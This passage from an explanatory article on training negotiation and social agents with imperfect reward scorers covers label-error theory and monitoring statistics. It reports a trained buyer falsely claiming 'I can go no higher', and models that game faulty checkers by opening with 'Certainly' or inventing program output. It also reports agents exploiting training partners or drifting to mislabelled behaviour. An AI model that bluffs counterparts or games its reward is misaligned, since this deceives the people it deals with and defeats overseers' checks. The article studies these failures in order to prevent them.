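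During training, the buyer first learned that low opening offers earned more reward, then went so low that sellers walked away. It raised its offers, and later lowered them again once it had learned to keep the seller talking. By the end it closed about 90% of the possible deals. On new products it earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and 0.01 for the same Qwen3 model before training. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer (0.41 against 0.18), though it closed fewer deals (75% against 91%).

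The reward formula contains only prices, so it does not penalize bluffing. In one published negotiation, a buyer with a budget of $56 opened at $10 and gradually raised its offer to $30. It then told the seller "I can go no higher", although its budget allowed $26 more. Liu and colleagues describe this as persuasion, and it got the deal. A user who wants to deal with the same seller again might object to the bluff.

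In the second study, a seller faces several buyers but has too few messages to bargain with all of them at length. Untrained models focused on whoever had made the highest early bid. When rewarded for profit, the seller learned to check whether other buyers had bigger budgets. It didn't need to be told to explore, because exploring led to more profitable sales.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) make a related argument against scoring individual turns. Such scores would require a judge or a rule about when to concede, and either would impose someone's idea of good strategy before the agent could find its own. Their sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The reward for a deal was the seller's own utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and the reward for a breakdown was −0.3. Sellers also received small penalties for malformed messages and long talks.

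Most of Tabacof and Joglekar's models improved with this single reward at the end, although giving every utterance the same score had failed in Sotopia-RL. The training methods may explain the different results. Yu and colleagues trained on one utterance at a time, so a score shared by the whole conversation gave the agent no information about any particular utterance. Tabacof and Joglekar instead compared complete negotiations with one another.

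At the standard learning rate, the gain from training ranged from zero for the smallest model (2.3 billion parameters) to 0.08 for the largest (31 billion). A 12-billion-parameter seller trained at three times that rate scored 0.60, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.52. The seller had scored 0.53 before training, so training accounted for only 0.07 of its final score.

Much of the sellers' gain was utility that the buyers lost. For the two largest models at the standard rate, the buyer's loss was about 90% of the seller's gain. At the tripled rate it was about half, because the two sides also found better combinations of terms. The reward counted only the seller's utility, so it did not favor the second outcome.

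### Formulas can be wrong too

A reward computed by a formula contains no labelling mistakes, but it can still measure the wrong thing. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models to imitate good negotiators, then trained them further with a formula that rewarded well-formed messages, consistent offers, and the share of the available gains that the agent captured.

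The last part of the formula caused the problem. Suppose a seller needs at least $50 and the buyer can pay at most $40. Walking away earns a reward of 0. Selling at $40 loses the seller $10, but the formula gave that a 0 too. Closing a deal could therefore raise an agent's reward but never lower it, so the agents learned to close deals.

After imitation, the 14-billion-parameter seller reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in only 49% of the negotiations where one was possible, because it held out for good terms. Training with the formula raised this to 99%, but the seller's share of the gains fell back to 40%, about where it had been before any training. In negotiations where no sensible deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter seller made a bad deal with an unfamiliar buyer 0.25% of the time after imitation and 6.5% of the time after training with the formula. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit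 penalty for deals below the seller's minimum, similar to the −1 that Liu and colleagues gave for going over budget.

Agents can also exploit the partner they practice with. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard rate, and its average score rose, mostly because of gains against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners. Over half of the seller's messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained stray fragments of code meant for the program. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that a reward written in code is still a proxy.

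A buyer may want something other than the lowest price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, asked 20 people to compare pairs of negotiations and say which had gone better, then fitted a score to their answers. The score has three parts: how far the price was below what the buyer would have paid, how far it was below the seller's first price, and how closely the product matched what the buyer had wanted. The product match received the largest weight. The fitted score ranked the preferred negotiation higher about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for profit alone. Oh and colleagues gave agents this score as feedback in the prompt rather than training on it, but it could serve as a reward, with a program computing it after people's judgments have set the weights.

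### Choosing between a scorer and a formula

When the objective depends only on quantities in the record, such as price, profit or a budget limit, a formula is a better choice than a language model. It takes almost no compute, and agents can't raise their score with persuasive wording. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the exact rules trained slightly better agents than the language model scorer did. All four negotiation styles were computable because Alice's moves were structured, so a few lines of code could compare two totals or look for a repeated proposal.

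The same styles are harder to compute once Alice speaks in sentences, because "I could live without the book" may be a new proposal or just a remark. The record doesn't include courtesy, honesty or the state of a relationship, so the user needs a scorer for these. Liu and colleagues object to scoring general approval, which favors agreeable behavior. But a scorer can answer a narrower question, such as whether Alice stated a false limit, if the transcript includes her real one. Neither their buyer study nor Tabacof and Joglekar's reports a comparison agent trained on a judge's scores, so the results show that a formula is enough for profit but don't show that a judge would have failed.

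The new hire needs both a program to compute the salary, with a large penalty for accepting less than the minimum, and a scorer to judge whether Alice, the agent, stayed flexible and courteous. Keeping the two scores separate also makes mistakes easier to find. If Alice becomes more courteous but accepts low salaries, the new hire can see from the scores that the style term has too much weight.

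## How wrong labels change what the agent learns

Any scorer that judges versatility or courtesy from a transcript will mislabel some episodes, and label accuracy alone doesn't determine how much this matters. Agents did better than their labels in the matrix games, but those trained on GPT-2's labels in negotiation did much worse than their labels. The effect depends largely on which episodes the scorer mislabels and whether the agent can learn to produce more of them.

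### Errors unrelated to the behavior

Suppose first that the scorer makes its mistakes at random. It gives a yes to a fraction a of the episodes that fail the objective (the false positive rate) and a no to a fraction b of those that meet it (the false negative rate), whatever else happened in them. If the agent's true success rate is q, the yes labels consist of the successes that the scorer recognizes and the failures that it lets through:

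expected label = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q

The constant a is the same for every policy, so it disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the average reward, leaving the true success rate multiplied by 1 − a − b. If a + b is below 1, this factor is positive, so a policy that succeeds more often also earns more yes labels, and the best policy is the same as with perfect labels. If a + b equals 1, every policy earns the same average label and the agent can't learn anything. If a + b is above 1, the ranking reverses and training makes the agent worse.

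Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, or J. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a scorer that guesses has a J of 0. (The baseline that rejected nearly every "versatile" negotiation was close to that.)

A J between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking of policies but shrinks the differences between them. The table compares a policy that succeeds in 60% of episodes with one that succeeds in 50%. The last column shows how many episodes of each policy are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

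| False positive rate a | False negative rate b | J | Yes labels, better policy | Yes labels, worse policy | Episodes of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 58% | 50% | 605 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 1,560 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 51% | 50% | 39,200 |

The number of episodes grows roughly as 1/J². A training algorithm doesn't run significance tests, but it has to average out the same noise.

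Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do in GRPO, an algorithm that has a language model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that score above the group's average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the labels, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

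The sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The table implies a fourfold increase because it includes random variation in small samples, while their estimate counts only the average progress per step.

They tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Unit tests judged each program, and the researchers flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

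| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The threshold falls where the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to show this. That prediction would not hold if training penalized moving away from the starting model, as language-model training often does. The final accuracy would then depend on the strength of the reward signal relative to the penalty, and a lower J weakens that signal.

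### Why false positives usually cost more

In two of those runs J was 0.3, yet the model did slightly worse with false positives than with false negatives, perhaps because successes were rare. For example, one policy might succeed 10% of the time and another 5%. If the scorer misses 70% of successes but never approves a failure, it approves 3% of the first policy's episodes and 1.5% of the second's, and about 1,530 episodes of each are enough to detect the difference. If the scorer instead approves every success and 70% of failures, the figures are 73% and 71.5%. The gap is the same, but detecting it takes about 14,000 episodes of each because the false approvals add noise.

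When success is common, the result reverses. For policies that succeed 95% and 90% of the time, the false negatives require 14,000 episodes and the false positives 1,530. Rad and colleagues derived a similar result for the late stage of training, when wrong answers disappear fastest if there are no false negatives. They cite this as support for their experimental result, although it implies the opposite. Their model never solved more than about a fifth of the problems, so it never reached that stage.

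Agents that start from scratch rarely succeed at first, and two studies of such agents also found false positives more harmful than false negatives. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019), a simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a target point. The reward was 1 near the target and −1 elsewhere, and the researchers randomly flipped the rewards for either failures or successes. The arm still learned the task when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

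Lin and colleagues then designed a reward with no false positives. The robot got credit only if its camera image matched the goal image exactly, which almost never happens. To get enough positive examples, they often relabelled a past attempt as though its goal had been the state it reached. With some further filtering, this reward worked nearly as well as one based on the true positions, even for pushing a rope into a given shape.

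*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards from vision-language models in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, the navigation game Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The model turned the agent's recent behavior and an instruction into lists of numbers and measured how similar they were, rather than answering yes or no. Agents that received this reward in addition to the game's own did worse than agents that received only the game's own. In Minigrid, agents scored 12.4 and 19.4 with two versions of the method and 24.9 without it.

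The similarity scores stayed high when the researchers reversed the order of two tasks, cut one of them out or added "do not" to the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent collected rewards for falling off cliffs. To compare missing rewards with undeserved ones, Huang and colleagues started from a perfect reward and either removed it from some of the subgoals or added a small bonus of 0.1 at places that deserved none. The added bonuses did more damage. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the same percentage meant a share of the subgoals for removed rewards and a share of the whole map for added bonuses.

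Their remedy was to give each reward only once, and only above a strict similarity threshold. They also subtracted the share of recent steps on which the same instruction had passed that threshold, which reduces a reward the agent can collect almost anywhere to almost nothing. For the weaker of the two versions, the Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, but the Crafter score fell from 9.4 to 8.0. A similar discount on a yes-or-no scorer would eventually cancel the reward for an agent that had learned to succeed every time, so it suits intermediate steps better than the final verdict.

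### Errors tied to one behavior

A language model's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose the user wants Alice never to repeat an offer, and her negotiations come in three types. In A, every offer is new. In B, she returns to an earlier offer after trying a different one, and the scorer usually misses the repetition. In C, she makes the same offer several times in a row, and the scorer nearly always detects it.

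| Behavior | Share of episodes at the start | Meets the objective | Chance of a yes label | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all offers new | 45% | yes | 85% | 85% |
| B: returns to an earlier offer | 10% | no | 90% | 10% |
| C: same offer in a row | 45% | no | 5% | 95% |

At the start, label accuracy is 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 82%. The average false positive rate is about 20% and the false negative rate 15%, so J is about 0.65. If the errors were random, Alice would improve steadily.

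But the policy that always chooses B earns the most yes labels, because B gets a yes 90% of the time and A gets one 85% of the time. If training reaches that policy, label accuracy is 10% and none of the negotiations meets the objective. The scorer hasn't changed, but the agent now produces only the kind of episode that the scorer usually gets wrong.

How soon the agent switches to B depends on the algorithm. DQN would switch once its estimates were accurate enough to distinguish B's average label of 0.90 from A's 0.85. REINFORCE's updates also depend on how often each behavior occurs. The average label at the start is 0.495, so the initial push toward A is 0.45 × (0.85 − 0.495) = 0.160, while the push toward B is only 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.495) = 0.041. In an idealized calculation with no sampling noise, A grows to more than 90% of episodes before B starts to displace it, and B then needs more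 than ten times as long to take over. A good agent produced by a short training run could therefore become a bad one if training continued much longer with the same scorer.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately created errors of this kind. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and built faults into the checker. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, and its accuracy leveled off below what it reached with a correct checker. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned to write Python code and invent the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports final accuracies of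 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

According to Egashira and colleagues, the damage depends on how common the wrongly rewarded behavior is at the start and whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers. Common behaviors that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared before they did any harm. B is fairly common and always fails, so wrongly rewarding it risks collapse.

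False negatives were less harmful, even when they were systematic. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, but later. A false negative pushes the agent toward other behavior, and the agent can still learn if some of that behavior is good and the scorer accepts it. If the scorer rejects every good episode of a certain kind, the agent can't learn that kind of behavior.

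### How accurate labels need to be

Gupta and Joshi report the most specific figures, which come from VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues. Training a language model with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Kwon and colleagues' scorer averaged 90% accuracy in negotiation, which falls between those two levels.

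These figures are better treated as a reason to be wary of mediocre judges than as a minimum accuracy for a usable one. If errors were random and balanced, a judge with 81% accuracy would have a J of about 0.6, and training should have helped. The judges' errors were probably tied to particular kinds of answer, as in the three-behavior example, where accuracy starts at 82%.

A more accurate checker can train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues had a checker accept answers slightly above or below the correct one, and the model stopped improving early. They then had it accept near misses on only one side, which removed about half of the checker's errors, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

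Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training was more tolerant of random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. They sometimes reversed the results for every attempt at a problem. Reversing up to 20% of these groups lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, though the uncertainty was wide enough that the losses could be larger.

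Reversing the labels on 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing them for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so a wrong label on one attempt distorts its comparison with all the others. When a whole group is reversed, its update points in exactly the wrong direction, but the correct groups outnumber the reversed ones. Individual errors are the closer comparison to Kwon and colleagues' negotiation experiment, because each episode there got its own label.

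Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. They ran each setup once. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The small judge approved more than 90% of the correct code, so its false negatives can't explain the decline. It also approved more incorrect code than the larger judge did.

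Most of this evidence comes from training language models on mathematics or code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which can be a misleading test case. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The effect of random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

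The algebra applies to any agent, and the robot and game studies support the finding that false positives are worse when success is rare. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because a language model usually starts with some ability at the task, while a game agent may have none. An agent that writes sentences could also discover phrases that raise its score, such as "Certainly", which an agent limited to five bargaining moves can't write. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had examined the checkers used for long agent tasks but hadn't studied how the checkers' errors affect training.

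### Errors that do no harm, or help

Some wrong rewards hardly matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of policy-gradient training, the family that includes REINFORCE and GRPO. It proves that, in this model, an error on a very rare behavior has little effect within a given training time. If B made up one episode in ten thousand instead of one in ten, mislabeling it would probably not affect a short run. The longer the training, the rarer the behavior has to be for this to hold. An error also tends to be harmless if the behavior still earns less than the agent's current average, because training then makes the behavior less common. A scorer that gave C a yes 20% of the time would be less accurate, but C would still decline.

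A wrong reward can also speed up learning. Suppose the best behavior deserves 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the mediocre behavior is much more common than the best one. Shang and colleagues showed that an agent trained on these correct rewards first concentrates on the mediocre behavior, where it can stay for a very long time. If the scorer wrongly gives that behavior −1, the agent moves directly to the best one. The agent in the three-behavior example is slow to reach B for the same reason, but the behavior it gets stuck on there is the one its user wants.

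Partial credit can change what a model learns when an objective has several parts. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, giving it either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only when it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, half points succeeded and the stricter reward failed, because a model that never follows both instructions earns no reward to learn from.

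These findings are difficult to use for choosing a scorer. Shang and colleagues trained language models with 13 reward models and tried to predict which would give the best results. A measure that ignored some harmless errors usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4. A user is therefore better off watching the training itself.

### Checks during training

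The share of yes labels is easy to track because the training program already has the labels. If the share stays close to 0% or 100%, the agent has little to learn from, as happened with the baseline's "versatile" labels. A rising share can mean either success or exploitation. In the three-behavior example, it rises from about 50% to 85% as A takes over, then to 90% as B replaces A, even though the true success rate falls to zero during that last rise.

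If the scorer rejected 15% of good episodes in tests before training, even a perfect agent should get a yes only 85% of the time. If the agent later gets a yes 90% of the time, over enough episodes to rule out chance, the old error rates no longer apply.

To find out why, the user has to look at errors by type of behavior. A program can sort episodes by features such as their length, the number of offers, the final split and whether any offer recurs. The user then labels a few episodes of each type by hand. Among 50 random episodes from the start of training in the example, about nine labels would be wrong, including four or five on the roughly five episodes of type B. The overall accuracy of 82% doesn't show this concentration of errors, but a table with one row per type does. A type is worrying if it earns many yes labels, fails by the user's judgment and is becoming more common.

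The hand labels also have to be recent. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It makes sense to check more than twice during a long training run. If a tenth of the yes-labelled episodes are failures, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Humans should do this labelling, because a second language model may make the same mistakes as the scorer, and the gap between model and human ratings can widen during training.

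Training can also include some correct labels. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker once every 10 steps largely restored learning where it had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Each step had 256 answers, so over 500 steps the two schedules would require 12,800 and 64,000 correct labels, which a program could easily provide but most users could not.

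The user can tell when to stop training from a few dozen hand labels, provided they have saved copies of the agent along the way. If B is spreading, the user can go back to a copy from before it spread, add a B negotiation to the prompt as a "no" example with the reason ("Alice returned to her first offer"), and confirm that the scorer catches such cases before training continues.

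## Measuring whether the labels match people's judgments

The user's own hand labels are the best check on a scorer, but most published accuracy figures rest on some other standard. A label can be correct in three senses:

- It matches a constructed objective, such as "Alice never makes the same proposal twice".
- It matches the judgment of people in general, which usually means a few paid annotators.
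- It matches the judgment of the user who stated the objective.

The researchers' rule and the user's judgment can differ even in a very short negotiation. In one of Kwon and colleagues' samples, Alice made a single offer and then accepted Bob's, which counts as versatile under the rule. Most readers would probably disagree, since she tried only one thing. The new hire might see her quick acceptance as just the flexibility they wanted, or as giving up. A scorer that answers yes would be correct under the rule but might not match the user's judgment.

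The 90% label accuracy in negotiation measures agreement with rules like this one. Kwon and colleagues based these rules on preferences that earlier research found in people, because in practice nobody has access to a user's true reward function.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa

Comparing labels with people's judgments takes more care, since the people must do the labelling and there are never many labels. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, published an unusually complete comparison. They trained a small chatbot to work out a user's interests and personality during a conversation and adapt its replies. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies during training. To earn full marks, a reply had to be natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and failing on any one of these made the reward 0. The researchers later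 drew 300 replies at random from the training logs and had human annotators judge them by the same criteria:

| | Annotators: yes | Annotators: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: yes | 124 | 21 | 145 |
| Scorer: no | 18 | 137 | 155 |
| Total | 142 | 158 | 300 |

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the two agree, (124 + 137)/300 = 87%.

The scorer correctly labeled 124 of the 142 good replies (87.3%) and 137 of the 158 bad ones (86.7%), so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two percentages, is 87.0%.

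Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The scorer labeled 48.3% of the replies yes, and the annotators labeled 47.3% yes. If their labels were independent, both would say yes to 0.483 × 0.473 = 22.9% of the replies and no to 0.517 × 0.527 = 27.2%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 50.1%, and κ = (0.870 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501) = 0.74. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

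The measures are close here because about half the replies were good, but they differ more when one answer is much more common than the other. The supervised baseline that rejected nearly every "versatile" negotiation was about 70% accurate, but its kappa would have been only 0.05 if half of its few yes labels were right. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out chatbots, shows a smaller gap. Its language-model judges agreed with one another 78% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.39, which implies they would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance.

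Kappa can mislead in the other direction once training has worked. Suppose the chatbot improved until 95% of its replies were good, but the scorer's error rates stayed the same. Accuracy and balanced accuracy would stay at 87%, but kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.36, because two raters who mostly say yes will often agree by chance. A drop in kappa during training therefore doesn't prove that the scorer has got worse. The false positive and false negative rates (13.3% and 12.7% here) are safer to compare over time.

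The 87% measures agreement with annotators, not with users, who were played by another copy of GPT-4o-mini. The 300 replies came from the whole of training, so the figure could hide a decline in agreement toward the end. The result also applies to only one kind of judgment. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the facts two user profiles shared, it got the exact number right 35% of the time.

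### How many labels a check needs

For an observed accuracy p on n randomly chosen episodes, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% agreement this gives:

| Episodes the user labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 250 | 5 points |

Fifty labels can be enough to show that a scorer is bad, but they are too few to confirm that it is good. A scorer that agrees with the user on 40 of 50 episodes could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 91%. In the VerifyBench figures, judges near the bottom of that range made a model worse, while judges just above the top made a model better.

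The false positive rate is even harder to measure, because only the failures count toward it. If ten of the 50 episodes are failures and the scorer passes two of them, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a scorer with a 14% error rate still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 20 episodes in a row right.

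Changes in the scorer's accuracy are the hardest thing to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% over a training run, and the user labels 50 episodes at the start and 50 at the end. A standard significance test would detect the fall only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the user would need to label about 200 episodes at each point.

When the scorer rarely gives a yes, a random sample contains almost none of the episodes that produce reward, so it makes sense to draw half the sample from the yes labels and half from the no labels. The results then need to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose the scorer approves 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the user checks 25 from each group, agreeing with 20 of the yes labels and 24 of the no labels. The raw agreement is 88%. But the sample suggests that about 800 of the approved episodes and 360 of the 9,000 rejected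 ones are good, so the scorer may be missing almost a third of the good behavior. That estimate relies on a single mistake among the rejected episodes, so the sensible next step is to label more of them.

### Ten users and their agents

Kwon and colleagues ran one experiment without a rule for what was correct. Ten people, who had not seen the researchers' definitions, each chose how they wanted an agent to negotiate, either by picking one of the four existing styles or by describing one in their own words. Four chose accommodating styles (polite, push-over, considerate and compromising), four chose tough ones such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious, and two chose versatile.

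Each user then read ten negotiations by an agent trained only to win points and picked three: one that showed the chosen style, one that didn't, and a third of either kind. For each, the user answered whether Alice had shown the style and added a short explanation. These answers became ρ₂ in the scorer's prompt, and the researchers trained an agent on the resulting labels. They also trained an opposite agent for each user by swapping the yes and no answers in the examples.

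Both agents then played ten test negotiations, and the user rated how well each one fitted the style, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The agents trained on the users' real answers averaged 3.72 (spread 1.2), and the opposite agents averaged 1.56 (spread 1.05). The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Three explained examples were enough to push an agent in a direction that its user recognized. This is the best evidence in the founding study that the method works for real people, but the test was easy because an agent trained to do the opposite of what a user wants should get a low rating. A neutral agent, such as the one that only tried to win points, might have scored 3, which would make the 3.72 much less impressive.

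The choice of styles also made the task easier. Eight of the ten users wanted an agent that was either soft or tough. Alice had only five kinds of move and couldn't write sentences, so "polite" could hardly mean much more than giving way. A scorer that could only tell soft bargaining from tough might have produced most of this result.

The users also rated the agents rather than the labels. The average rating of 3.72 could equally be due to the scorer misinterpreting some users, training being too short, or Bob refusing to cooperate. A high rating wouldn't prove that the labels were right either, because agents in the matrix games did well with labels that were often wrong.

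The missing test would have taken little extra work, because each user had already read 20 test negotiations to rate them. Asking one more question, "Did Alice show your style, yes or no?", would have produced 200 labels to compare with the scorer's. That is enough for a fair overall estimate, but with only 20 labels per person, the margin of error for any one user would have been about 18 percentage points. Later studies with 30 participants did collect labels from the users themselves.

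### GPT-4 and human raters in Sotopia

Comparisons with people in general are much more common. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reported one of the most detailed in *SOTOPIA*, which introduced the Sotopia environment. They drew 200 conversations at random and had several screened crowd workers score each character on the seven dimensions, with a written reason for every score. They then averaged the workers' scores. GPT-4 did the same task with the same instructions.

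The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
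| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

GPT-4's scores matched people's judgments reasonably well on whether a character got what it wanted, but poorly on most other things. The correlation for secrets may be low partly because characters rarely revealed any. Nearly every score was 0, so a few disagreements would be enough to lower the correlation. However, those few cases are the ones that matter to a user who wants to keep something secret.

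A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct labels. If a model scored every conversation two points higher than people did, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs, and GPT-4 did tend to score higher when it disagreed with people. Inflated scores cause false positives when the reward depends on a fixed cutoff, such as a score of at least 7 on the agent's goal. A conversation that people would score 6 would get an 8 with the two extra points, and the agent would be rewarded for it.

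The human average is also an imperfect target. Agreement among the crowd workers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 on a variant that assumes guesses are spread evenly over the categories. Averaging hides this disagreement and treats someone who cares far more than others about the relationship as noise. If that person is the user, the agent should learn from them rather than from the average. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the wider literature, arguing that language-model judges match people's combined judgments well but that their standardized criteria hide how individuals differ.

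Newer models match people's judgments more closely, but they still agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared a GPT-5.4 judge of suggestions for improving user interfaces with expert annotators and found that the judge had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged conservative judgments raised its kappa with the annotators' majority view from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, while pairs of experts averaged 0.72.

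The researchers treat that 0.72 as the ceiling, so they report that GPT-5.5 reaches 82% of human agreement. This is fair when the target is what people in general think. For a single user, the natural ceiling is how often that user gives the same answer when asked twice, which may well be higher.

### When the agent trains on the ratings

All of these figures describe a judge scoring behavior that had not been trained to earn its high scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens after such training. In each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 social scenarios, and pairs of language models played each one ten times with different characters. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how far each character had achieved its goal. The researchers kept the highly rated conversations and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate them.

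The small model imitated two kinds of conversation. In behavior cloning, GPT-4 played both characters. In self-reinforcement, the small model played both and learned from the highest-rated fifth of its own conversations in each scenario. The best agent was trained with behavior cloning and then self-reinforcement. The update uses no numerical reward, but the ratings still determine which behavior the agent repeats, so a judge's mistakes can spread much as they would through a reward.

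For the test, each agent talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations drawn from the 14 hardest scenarios, and both GPT-4 and human annotators scored how well it achieved its goal:

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After behavior cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
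| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4, not trained this way | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

After training, GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as GPT-4 itself (5.71 against 5.89), but people still rated it about a point lower than GPT-4. Training raised the small model's score by 2.46 points according to GPT-4 and by 1.40 according to people, so people saw a little over half of the improvement that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also became worse at telling this agent's good conversations from its bad ones, as the correlation between its goal scores and people's fell from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 for the best trained one.

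Selection alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose two conversations both deserve a 5, and GPT-4 gives one a 7 and the other a 4. Only the overrated one gets into the training set. If the extra two points came from something the agent can copy, such as a confident closing line, the agent will do it more often, and GPT-4 will overrate the next batch too.

It's less clear how much of the gap this mechanism explains. Most of the increase came with behavior cloning, so GPT-4 may have favored writing that resembled its own, but it overrated its own conversations much less, which counts against that explanation. After self-reinforcement alone, where the agent learned only from its own best-rated conversations, the gap grew modestly while the correlation rose to 0.86.

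The sample was also small, at 28 conversations per agent. Even the improvement that people saw narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether the gap grew. They also discarded annotations when two people differed by more than five points on the goal, and collected about a fifth of the data again, mostly because of strong disagreements. The human scores therefore show less disagreement than people's unfiltered scores would.

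Still, the direction matches what the theory of wrong labels predicts, and Sotopia-RL later reported smaller gains in human ratings than in GPT-4o's ratings. Agreement measured before training is best treated as an upper estimate of agreement afterward.

### Checks against outcomes and other judges

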